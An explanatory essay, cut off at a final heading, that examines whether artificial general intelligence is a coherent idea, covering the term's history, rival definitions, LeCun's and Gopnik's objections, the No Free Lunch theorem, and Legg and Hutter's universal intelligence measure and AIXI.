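# Is artificial general intelligence a coherent idea? Generality, human-level AI and the alternatives

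## What people mean by artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle a very wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made AGI its mission, and in September 2026 it announced that AGI had probably arrived. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, agreed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Researchers have never agreed on any of these either, and some think the idea is too confused for anything to count as AGI.

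Astra is a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word in a passage. Predicting the next word well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and companies then train the models further to follow instructions, write code and operate other software. To compare such systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Because a score means little on its own, they often add a human baseline, which is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Even a well-defined benchmark can produce very different scores for the same model, depending on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the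 model's reasoning from one request to the next. The testers also compared the number of actions Astra took with a median human's, and the AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer.

### Where the term came from

The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. AI's founders, in the 1950s and 1960s, largely wanted to build machines with the broad intelligence of a person, a goal also known by the older phrase "human-level AI". Progress was slow, and much of the field turned to narrower problems that it could solve. John McCarthy, one of the founders, complained in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* that researchers were redefining AI to hand back to people parts of the job that a human-level program should do itself.

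The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in nearly any industrial or military job, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud doubted that AI would ever match the human level exactly. He thought it would develop through unexpected forms and surpass that level.

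The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did not know of Gubrud's paper when he and Cassio Pennachin were choosing a book title in about 2002. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and a conference series of the same name helped to spread the term. One chapter, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), was online by August 2002 and described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything".

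Another candidate was "strong AI", the term used by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but it implied that other AI was weak, which seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built a strong chess program. The philosopher John Searle had also used the phrase in a different sense, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" was already a term in psychology, where it is connected with the general factor, or *g*, the statistical factor that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Goertzel, who spread the term "artificial general intelligence", liked this association but was less happy with the word "general", because no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. Many of the term's critics base their case on the same point.

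Some researchers adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" because they thought their colleagues were settling for machines that could do only one thing, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes "AGI" as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative". She thinks it split the field into people doing the real work and people wasting their time, although the supposed time-wasting (on games, for instance) later helped advance machine intelligence.

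The meaning of AGI has since changed. Robots kept failing at physical tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, and according to Mitchell, the common definitions then dropped the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The early AGI researchers also expected superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the human level, to come after AGI. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. That usage confuses how able a system is with how broad it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while Agüera y Arcas counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate.

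### Human-level and human-like

People often use "human-level" and "human-like" interchangeably. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) separate the two: human-like AI thinks the way people do, human-level AI performs as well as people do, and neither implies the other. A chess engine that searches millions of positions plays far above human level, but not in a human way. A faithful simulation of how someone remembers a shopping list, including what they forget, would be human-like but of little practical use.

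Most definitions of AGI require a machine to match human ability, not to resemble humans. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that general intelligence "does not necessarily require the accurate simulation of human intelligence". *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) disagrees, arguing that anyone who speculates about intelligence without starting from the human kind soon ends up in metaphysics, and that no machine without language should count as AGI. This is a fair reason to begin with humans when explaining the word "intelligence", but it does not show that a machine must work internally as humans do, since a system could use language by quite different means.

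Subasioglu and Subasioglu want human-like AI for a more practical reason. They argue that a definition that mentions only performance gives researchers no guidance about what to build. That may be true, but such a definition can still help people recognize success. For example, people could tell whether a car was faster than a horse, even though that standard didn't explain how to build one.

The term "human-level" is also misleading because it suggests a system about as good as a person at everything. Such a system is unlikely, since computers already multiply large numbers far better than people do, and a machine that matched people at everything else would still be far ahead at arithmetic. For this reason, Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, prefers "human-capable", meaning at least as good as people in every major aspect of human intelligence and possibly much better in some.

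### Doing or learning, and how much

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by capability and scope. Capability is whether the system can already do the tasks or can learn to do them. Scope ranges from anything at all, through anything important and anything humans can do, to only the important things that humans can do. The team, which includes the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, wants to replace AGI with something else, but the sorting is useful whether or not one agrees.

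In its charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on what systems do, and it has the narrowest of the four scopes, which the word "most" narrows further. OpenAI has not replaced it, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission without defining AGI. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more directly financial criterion, which counts AGI as reached once OpenAI's systems have generated more than $100 billion in profit and doesn't specify any abilities.

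In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes the proposal. Nilsson claimed that with real human-level AI, "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated", as quoted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). He wrote of "human-level" AI, not AGI. The test measures what machines can do, but Nilsson hoped it would be passed by general-purpose systems that people could teach any of thousands of jobs.

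Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes a system with a wider scope, able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", in a remark that Goldfeder and colleagues take from a 2024 article by Mitchell. His description isn't limited to paid work, but the word "cognitive" excludes physical work such as plumbing.

Goertzel's definition is harder to place in the grid. In 2014 he described AGI as "a synthetic intelligence that has a general scope and is good at generalization", which mentions neither humans nor work. In their introduction to an earlier volume on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel likewise wrote of a general-purpose capability not restricted to any narrow collection of problems. The stress on generalization puts the definition on the learning side. The grid has no category for its scope, which is very broad but falls short of "anything", because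 Goertzel denies that any real system could do everything.

| Scope | Can do the tasks | Can learn to do them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence (success across all computable environments) | Voss; Goertzel, as the nearest fit |
| Anything important | — | Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the replacement that Goldfeder and colleagues propose |
| Anything humans can do | Hassabis (cognitive tasks only) | François Chollet's efficiency at acquiring new skills, with humans as the reference |
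| The important things humans do | OpenAI's charter; Nilsson's employment test; Gubrud's 1997 definition | Nilsson's teachable systems |

The definitions differ enough that a system could count as AGI under one and not under another. A bright ten-year-old can do almost no economically valuable work but can learn to do a great deal of it. A machine might handle most office jobs but be unable to learn a new one after its training ended. The machine comes closer than the child to meeting the charter's definition, but not a definition like Voss's. This is why Musser can write that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

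### Four charges of incoherence

Critics who call AGI incoherent raise at least four different objections. Goldfeder and colleagues list the charter's definition twice in their table of failed definitions, once under OpenAI's name and once, by mistake, under a DeepMind team's. They call it inconsistent in one row and impossible to assess in the other. Both objections could be right, but answering them would take different evidence.

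One objection to artificial general intelligence is that the concept contradicts itself. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that humans are specialists, so anyone who defines general intelligence by the range of human abilities is misusing the word "general". A single consistent sense of "general" that a limited system could satisfy would refute this objection. Goertzel's sense, in which generality comes in degrees, is an obvious candidate.

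Another objection is that AGI has no definite threshold. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to concede something similar in 2024, when he told an interviewer that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. To refute the objection, someone would have to set the tasks, the comparison group and the pass mark in advance, and independent judges would then have to agree on which systems had passed. Goertzel doesn't see the lack of a threshold as a problem, because biologists study viruses without a crisp definition of life. That seems right for research, but it is less helpful to a regulator, or to two companies whose contract depends on the date AGI is achieved.

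Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and denies that the term refers to anything. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. Different problems need different abilities, and some abilities work against each other. Young children, for example, are fast, flexible learners but poor long-term planners, and Gopnik thinks the two are connected. Researchers could refute the claim that AGI names no single real property by finding one that can be measured in people and in machines of very different designs, and that predicts how well each of them will do on new tasks.

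The remaining complaint is that the concept is needlessly human-centred. Even Goertzel, who is no opponent of AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". The complaint would be refuted if comparison with humans were shown to serve a purpose that no other standard could. Paid work is the most likely place to find such a purpose, because people currently do the work and a forecast about replacing them can hardly avoid mentioning them.

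A definition can have one fault without having another. "Uses fewer actions than the median human on ARC-AGI-3" contains no contradiction and sets an exact threshold, but it is entirely human-centred. Goertzel's definition doesn't refer to humans, and it also doesn't set a threshold.

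## Whether any intelligence, including the human kind, is general

The claim that the idea of AGI contradicts itself comes mainly from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Choe's *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (2022) quotes a Facebook post from May 2022 in which LeCun wrote that "there is no such thing as AGI" and that "even humans are specialized". In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called the term "kind of a misnomer". By the end of 2025 he had called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

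LeCun does not doubt that machines will match people. In an interview, LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he says he has no question that they will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. His quarrel is with the word "general", and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. By "AGI", people mean AI at the human level.
2. Humans do well at only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks.
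3. Humans seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.
4. So human intelligence is not general, and "general" is the wrong word for AI that matches it.

The first premise is true of many definitions of AGI, though not of Goertzel's, which doesn't mention humans. The premise about blind spots explains why people might wrongly believe they are general, but it can't show that the belief is wrong. It is also only partly true, since people know that they can't see ultraviolet light, and they discovered all the human weaknesses that LeCun lists.

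That leaves the claim about the tiny fraction and LeCun's unstated assumption that something must do well at much more than a tiny fraction of possible tasks to count as general.

### Chess, cats and bats

LeCun's favourite example is chess. If human intelligence were general, he says, a $30 gadget couldn't beat people at it. People lose because they can't hold enough of the tree of possible moves and replies in memory, or search it fast enough. Goldfeder and colleagues, whose team includes LeCun, argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player, is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are all bad at it. It is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does.

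Moravec's paradox, which Scientific American dates to 1988, is the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. LeCun gives the example that computers mastered calculus decades ago, yet as of late 2025 robots still couldn't do what any cat can. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the paradox to evolution, arguing that walking and seeing feel effortless because human survival depended on them, unlike chess, which feels hard. They also cite echolocation, which bats do well and humans do not.

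Goldfeder and colleagues call it circular to argue that human intelligence is general because people can train for almost anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They say this argument defines generality by what humans can do and then finds that humans have it. They add that people adapt well only to the kinds of task that evolution prepared them for. Even Magnus Carlsen, the extreme case of human adaptation to chess, loses to chess engines.

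These examples show that humans have limits, but not that humans are narrow, because narrowness depends on how many tasks someone can do rather than how well they do each one. Carlsen can also cook dinner and explain a move to a child, which the engine cannot. Similarly, a decathlete who loses the 100 metres to a specialist sprinter is still a generalist. Moravec's paradox mostly shows that people misjudge how much computation a task needs. If anything, it adds to the list of difficult things an ordinary person can do. Some blind people learn to get around by listening to the echoes of their tongue clicks, although much less precisely than a bat, so echolocation isn't a clean example either.

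Demis Hassabis made a different point about chess when he answered LeCun on X in December 2025. He found it amazing that humans could invent chess, science and the 747 with brains that "were evolved for hunter gathering". This is a good reply to the claim that people adapt only to tasks of evolutionary importance, because our ancestors did not need chess to survive. But it gives the individual brain too much credit, since the 747 took many people to invent and relied on mathematics developed over several centuries.

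The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer agrees with LeCun that human intelligence isn't general, but he accounts better for what people inherit from earlier generations. In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), he says that human intelligence is "not general at all". Every species has the intelligence that suits its niche, and ants cope with extreme climates and chemical conditions that a person couldn't. But the human niche is peculiar because it keeps changing. Each generation inherits the last one's inventions and adds more, so children constantly have to learn the rules of new games, and people also invent tools for thinking, such as mathematics. This may be a specialization, but it is in tasks that didn't exist when the species evolved, and many people would call that generality.

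### Gopnik's several intelligences

Alison Gopnik argues that general intelligence does not exist because different abilities conflict with each other, not because humans fail at many tasks. She says there is no "one magic thing" called intelligence that anyone could have more or less of.

In a 2025 episode of the Mindscape podcast, *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, Gopnik uses an idea from computer science to explain the conflict. When a problem has a huge number of possible solutions, one way to search is to change the current solution slightly and keep any improvement. This is efficient, but it will never find a much better solution that is very different from the current one. The other way is to jump around at random, which finds distant solutions but wastes a lot of time on useless ones. Gopnik calls these exploiting and exploring, and thinks that adults are built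 for the first and children for the second. In her experiments, adults did better when the right hypothesis was obvious, but four-year-olds did better than college undergraduates when it was unlikely.

Nobody can do both kinds of search at once, but one can follow the other. The standard method, simulated annealing, starts with wild jumps and gradually settles into small adjustments. Gopnik suggests childhood is evolution's version of it. The abstract of her 2025 Santa Fe Institute lecture, *Transmission Versus Truth*, adds a third stage, old age, for caregiving and passing on culture. According to the abstract, the stages together allow "maximal adaptation to changing and variable environments".

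Gopnik's evidence counts against a single all-purpose ability, but not against humans' ability to do many kinds of tasks, which can come from having many different abilities.

### What a Turing machine can and cannot do

Hassabis's main reply was that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to succeed across all computable environments. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in whatever it is learning, but he wrote that a general system is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains, and the large AI models that companies now build, as "approximate Turing Machines". Elon Musk agreed with him.

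In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. He proved that one such machine could imitate any other if its tape began with a description of that other machine. A system is Turing-complete if it can do the same, which means it could run any computer program given unlimited time and memory. No physical object has unlimited memory, which is why Hassabis says "approximate".

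Goldfeder and colleagues say it is far from obvious that brains are Turing-complete. A person with a pencil, a rulebook and plenty of paper surely is, since Turing had human clerks in mind when he designed his machine. But Turing-completeness is a very low bar. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, is Turing-complete, and nobody thinks it is intelligent.

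Running a program is also different from finding one. Someone could follow a chess engine's code by hand and in principle beat Carlsen without learning anything about chess. In practice the game would never finish, because an ordinary processor performs about a billion steps in a second, and a person doing one step a second would need about 32 years to do the same.

Hassabis claimed more than this, because he wrote of *learning* anything computable. No computer program can learn literally anything computable. For any program that always predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, a computer can build a string by running the program at each step and writing down the digit it did not predict. The string is therefore computable, but the program gets every digit wrong no matter how much time, memory and data it has. If brains are approximately Turing machines, such a string exists for each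 brain too.

The string is contrived, and nobody needs to predict it. Hassabis could make the weaker claim that people can learn an enormous variety of computable things. That seems true, but the evidence for it is the variety of things people have learned, and the appeal to Turing machines adds very little.

Goldfeder and colleagues replied in February 2026 that theoretical powers are irrelevant, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". LeCun's example of researchers ignoring these limits is the General Problem Solver, a program Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. Its premise was that a machine could solve any problem stated as a search, provided it could check a proposed answer. But most interesting searches turned out to be far too long. For example, a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through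 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 20 cities there are about 60 million billion.

This reply to the Turing-machine argument works, because an ability that would take billions of years to exercise hardly counts as an ability. But it doesn't follow that the tiny fraction of possible problems people can solve is a fair measure of their generality. That depends on what the other problems are like.

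### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun argues from the No Free Lunch theorems, best known from a 1997 paper by David Wolpert and William Macready, that there "can never be a completely general intelligence". In the version for learning, a learner sees the right answers for some inputs and has to predict the others. All learners have the same expected error on the inputs they haven't seen when that error is averaged equally over every possible way of assigning answers to inputs.

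For example, suppose someone has three ropes, thin, medium and thick, and wants to know which will hold a certain load. Each rope either holds or breaks, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of results. A predictor sees what happens to the thin and medium ropes and must guess whether the thick one will hold. One predictor, Repeat, guesses that the thick rope will do whatever the medium rope did. Another, Switch, guesses the opposite.

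| Thin | Medium | Thick | Repeat | Switch | Could happen if thicker ropes are stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong | yes |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right | no |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right | no |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong | no |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong | yes |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right | no |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right | yes |
| no | no | no | right | wrong | yes |

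Over all eight rows, Repeat and Switch are each right four times. A cleverer predictor would do no better, because whatever the first two ropes do, exactly two rows remain possible. The thick rope holds in one and breaks in the other, so any guess is right in only one of them.

Now suppose thicker ropes are stronger, so whenever one rope holds, every thicker rope holds too. That leaves four rows. If they are equally likely, Repeat is right in three and Switch in one. Neither predictor has changed, but Repeat does better because it happens to suit this pattern.

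LeCun is therefore right that no learner can do better than any other on average across all possible problems. Angshul Majumdar likewise concludes in *The Relativity of AGI* that a learner can succeed only if it is biased towards certain kinds of problem.

But the average over all problems is a strange thing to care about. With 20 ropes there are 1,048,576 possible sets of results, and only 21 of them obey the rule that thicker ropes are stronger. Other rules would pick out other small groups, but most of the million sets have no useful pattern, so a learner that fails to predict them isn't missing anything. LeCun observes that by any measure of complexity almost everything is random and only a tiny number of things are simple, which he takes as a reason why no intelligence can be general. But it also means that a learner that found every simple pattern would still succeed at only a tiny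 fraction of possible problems, so we can infer almost nothing from the size of that fraction about whether humans are narrow.

The theorem does not settle how wide a range of problems a learner with a single set of biases can handle in the actual world, where objects persist, causes come before effects, and thicker ropes are stronger. That is an empirical question, and the range seems to be quite wide, since the same kind of brain has learned both plumbing and algebra.

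Goldfeder and colleagues also put the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads a finite supply of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. This is a separate argument, since the No Free Lunch result holds even for learners with unlimited energy. The energy argument also assumes that every task needs its own share. Learning to read takes a child years, but it makes thousands of later tasks easier. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they have a common structure and hurt when they compete. How much a system loses by being broad therefore depends on the tasks and can't be predicted from the theorem.

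### General with respect to what?

If success always depends on which problems come up, a claim of generality ought to name them. *The Relativity of AGI* builds this into a formal definition. A system counts as AGI only relative to four things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The definition has nine conditions, and the one for breadth is

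P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here P is the probability over tasks drawn at random from the distribution, θ is the pass mark, and δ is the permitted failure rate. If δ is 5%, the system must have at least a 95% chance of passing a randomly drawn task.

Majumdar then proves that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. In the proof, the first distribution consists entirely of a task the system does well, the second consists entirely of a task it does badly, and the pass marks fall in between. The proof is valid, but a distribution containing a single task hardly tests breadth, so it doesn't show how much the verdict would vary between distributions that someone might seriously propose.

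Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can destroy a system's status as AGI. The proof doesn't support this, because it requires a shift larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose a system fails on 1% of draws and the limit is 5%. It exceeds the limit only if more than four percentage points of probability move onto tasks it fails. Only a system already at the limit could lose its status through a tiny change.

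A simpler, more useful result in the paper is that the best guarantee across all possible task distributions is the system's score on its worst task. A system would therefore need to have no weak tasks to be general without reference to any distribution.

None of this makes generality incoherent. A car's fuel economy also depends on where and how someone drives it, and a figure given without driving conditions is close to meaningless, so regulators specify a standard test drive. People can dispute whether the test resembles real driving and still accept that fuel economy exists.

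### Absolute and comparative generality

"General" can mean two things. Absolute generality is success at every possible task. Nothing could have it, because the possible tasks include some that no program can do, such as determining for every program whether it will ever stop running. Comparative generality is a matter of degree. One system is more general than another if it can do, or learn to do, a wider range of the tasks in a given collection. A person is more general than a chess engine on almost any collection that people would use in practice. Comparing a person with a bat is harder because each can do things that the other can't, so the result depends on how much weight the collection gives to tasks such as echolocation.

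English speakers often use "general" in a limited sense. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner sends patients to a surgeon. Yet when the AI researcher François Chollet writes that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense, Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms. Their objection works against claims of absolute generality, but not against claims of comparative generality.

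Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing about semantics, and reply that semantics matter a great deal when a word names the goal of a whole field. They argue that the belief that humans are general has led people to define AGI as imitating humans, which they consider too modest a goal. They may be right about the goal, but their objection is to aiming for the human range of abilities, and it would be just as strong if the word "general" were consistent.

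The disagreement is more about vocabulary than about what machines will be able to do. One commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that LeCun denies that AGI exists but accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. The commenter wrote that most people would call that AGI. It is also very close to Hassabis's own description of AGI, which compares machines with people and doesn't rely on Turing machines. That description does use human abilities as its list of tasks, and LeCun's examples show that someone could have chosen a different list.

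## A definition of intelligence that does not mention humans

A list of tasks that doesn't depend on human abilities could include every task that a computer program can set. Legg and Hutter (2007) built a definition of intelligence on that idea in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed experts' informal definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned this into a formula that doesn't mention people.

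They had practical reasons for avoiding human tests. An IQ score compares a person with other people, and there is no comparable population of machines, because some machines are vastly more capable than others and the spread changes with technology. IQ tests also rest on the assumption that the test-taker is more than a set of tricks for answering IQ questions. A computer program can be just that, and get a respectable score while being almost useless for anything else. The Turing test rewards a machine for making typing errors and pretending to be slow at arithmetic.

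### Agents, environments and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The framework uses rewards instead of instructions because the agent may not understand language. People train dogs with treats for the same reason.

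One of their examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses whether the coins will show zero, one or two heads, then sees the result and wins a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time, and each of the other guesses wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

An agent's score in an environment, V, is its expected total reward, meaning the average total over all the ways the interaction could go. The interaction can last forever, so Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. This keeps V between 0 and 1.

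They include every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Chance is allowed, provided that a program can calculate the odds. They leave out uncomputable environments because nobody could run a test in them, and because most would have too little structure for an agent to learn anything.

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so it is impossible to give them all the same positive weight and add up the results. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Because the weights are unequal, the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply. IQ tests also rely on Occam's razor. Test-takers are expected to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k =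 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Weighting simple environments more heavily rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simpler explanation.

Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have a very high K, because any program that prints them has to contain more or less the whole sequence. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ, is then

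Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where μ is an environment and Σ means adding up over all of them.

Suppose there were only three environments, a coin game, a maze and a card game. (The complexities here are unrealistically small, to keep the sums easy.)

| Environment | K | Weight | V for agent A | V for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
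| Card game | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A's universal intelligence is 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.253. Agent B's is about 0.241. A scores slightly higher even though B is far better at two of the three games, because the coin game counts twice as much as the maze and eight times as much as the card game.

The formula ranks simple agents in the order most people would expect. Deep Blue scores very low, because it can only play chess and chess has a tiny weight. A basic program that records which actions have brought rewards after each observation scores higher, and one that also remembers the previous step scores higher still. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank. They wondered whether people might do no better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specializes in handling information from the human senses.

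### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. It starts by assigning every computable environment a probability proportional to 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that made the observation likely and lowers the probability of the others. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

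AIXI's starting probabilities match the weights in the formula, so it scores highest more or less by construction. No computer could run it, but it remains influential as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg and Hutter, treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

### Changing the reference machine

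The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a message depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call the chosen machine the reference machine. If on a different reference machine the coin game has complexity 3, the maze 2 and the card game still 5, B scores about 0.303 and A only 0.166. B was just behind A before and now has nearly twice A's score, although the agents and the games have not changed.

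Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. That hardly matters for the complexity of a very long string, but it can matter for the weights because they are powers of two. A difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and in the example a single bit was enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

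Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how bad the effect could be by constructing reference machines that make AIXI fail. Leike and Hutter take any routine that a computer could follow and add an environment in which the first departure from it brings zero reward forever. They then choose the reference machine so that this environment gets a very high starting probability, say 91%. AIXI now expects a reward of at most 0.09 from departing, even if departing would bring the maximum reward of 1 in every other environment. So as long as AIXI expects a reward of more than 0.1 from the routine, it never departs. It therefore never sees any evidence against the added environment, and the 91% never falls. In a game of predicting 0s and 1s, this can keep AIXI on a routine that gets only one digit in three right, which is worse than guessing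 at random.

An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score almost as low as possible on another. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. This result is stronger than Majumdar's proof about AGI, which used distributions containing a single task. Leike and Hutter give every environment some weight and still get absurd rankings. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

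An obvious remedy is to forbid contrived machines. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure can't be unbiased without some such restriction, but nobody has found a principled one. One possible rule is that the reference machine and some standard machine must be able to imitate each other with short programs. The choice of standard machine is arbitrary, though, and the rule may not exclude much, because the machine behind the 91% threat needs only four extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no solution.

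AIXI itself is easier to repair. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a good exploration method eases the problem, because the agent then tries actions that its starting probabilities would rule out. This helps the agent learn, but it doesn't determine which reference machine to use when scoring it.

### Other objections

No program can calculate K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what all the shorter ones eventually do, and some of them may run forever. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, and in practice they check for as many as they can. This seems a good answer, because if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could design an obviously regular sequence that passed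 them all.

The formula also ignores how much computing an agent does. Legg and Hutter think it should, since a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They would even count a huge table of precomputed answers as intelligent if it performed well enough. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that this makes building intelligence look easier than it is, because a program could search through every possibility. The rat example is a fair argument for ignoring brain size, but it doesn't address speed. The environment in the formula waits for each action, so taking a century over every decision would not lower an agent's score.

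A different difficulty is that the formula only counts success at getting rewards set by the environment. Legg and Hutter concede that a reward is an interpretation of the world, and that in humans it happens inside the agent. They put rewards in the environment because an agent that controlled its own could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They argue that this is not very limiting, because an environment can reward anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle. But the score still mixes ability with motivation. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that tries to get as little reward as possible. This is just as hard as getting as much as possible, since inverting the rewards turns one problem into the other, yet this version has the lowest score of any agent. A clever person who found the games boring would also do badly.

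It is also unclear whether anyone should care about most of these environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe roughly estimate that the 16 or so simplest ones carry about 95% of the weight. Many simple environments give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but those at or below 100 determine almost the entire score. Legg and Hutter defend their measure by arguing that an agent with a very high score would have to do well in most simple environments and many complex ones, which would make it extremely useful. That is reasonable for very high scores, but at lower scores, two agents can get the same score by succeeding in quite different environments, and only one of them may be useful.

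### Turning the definition into a test

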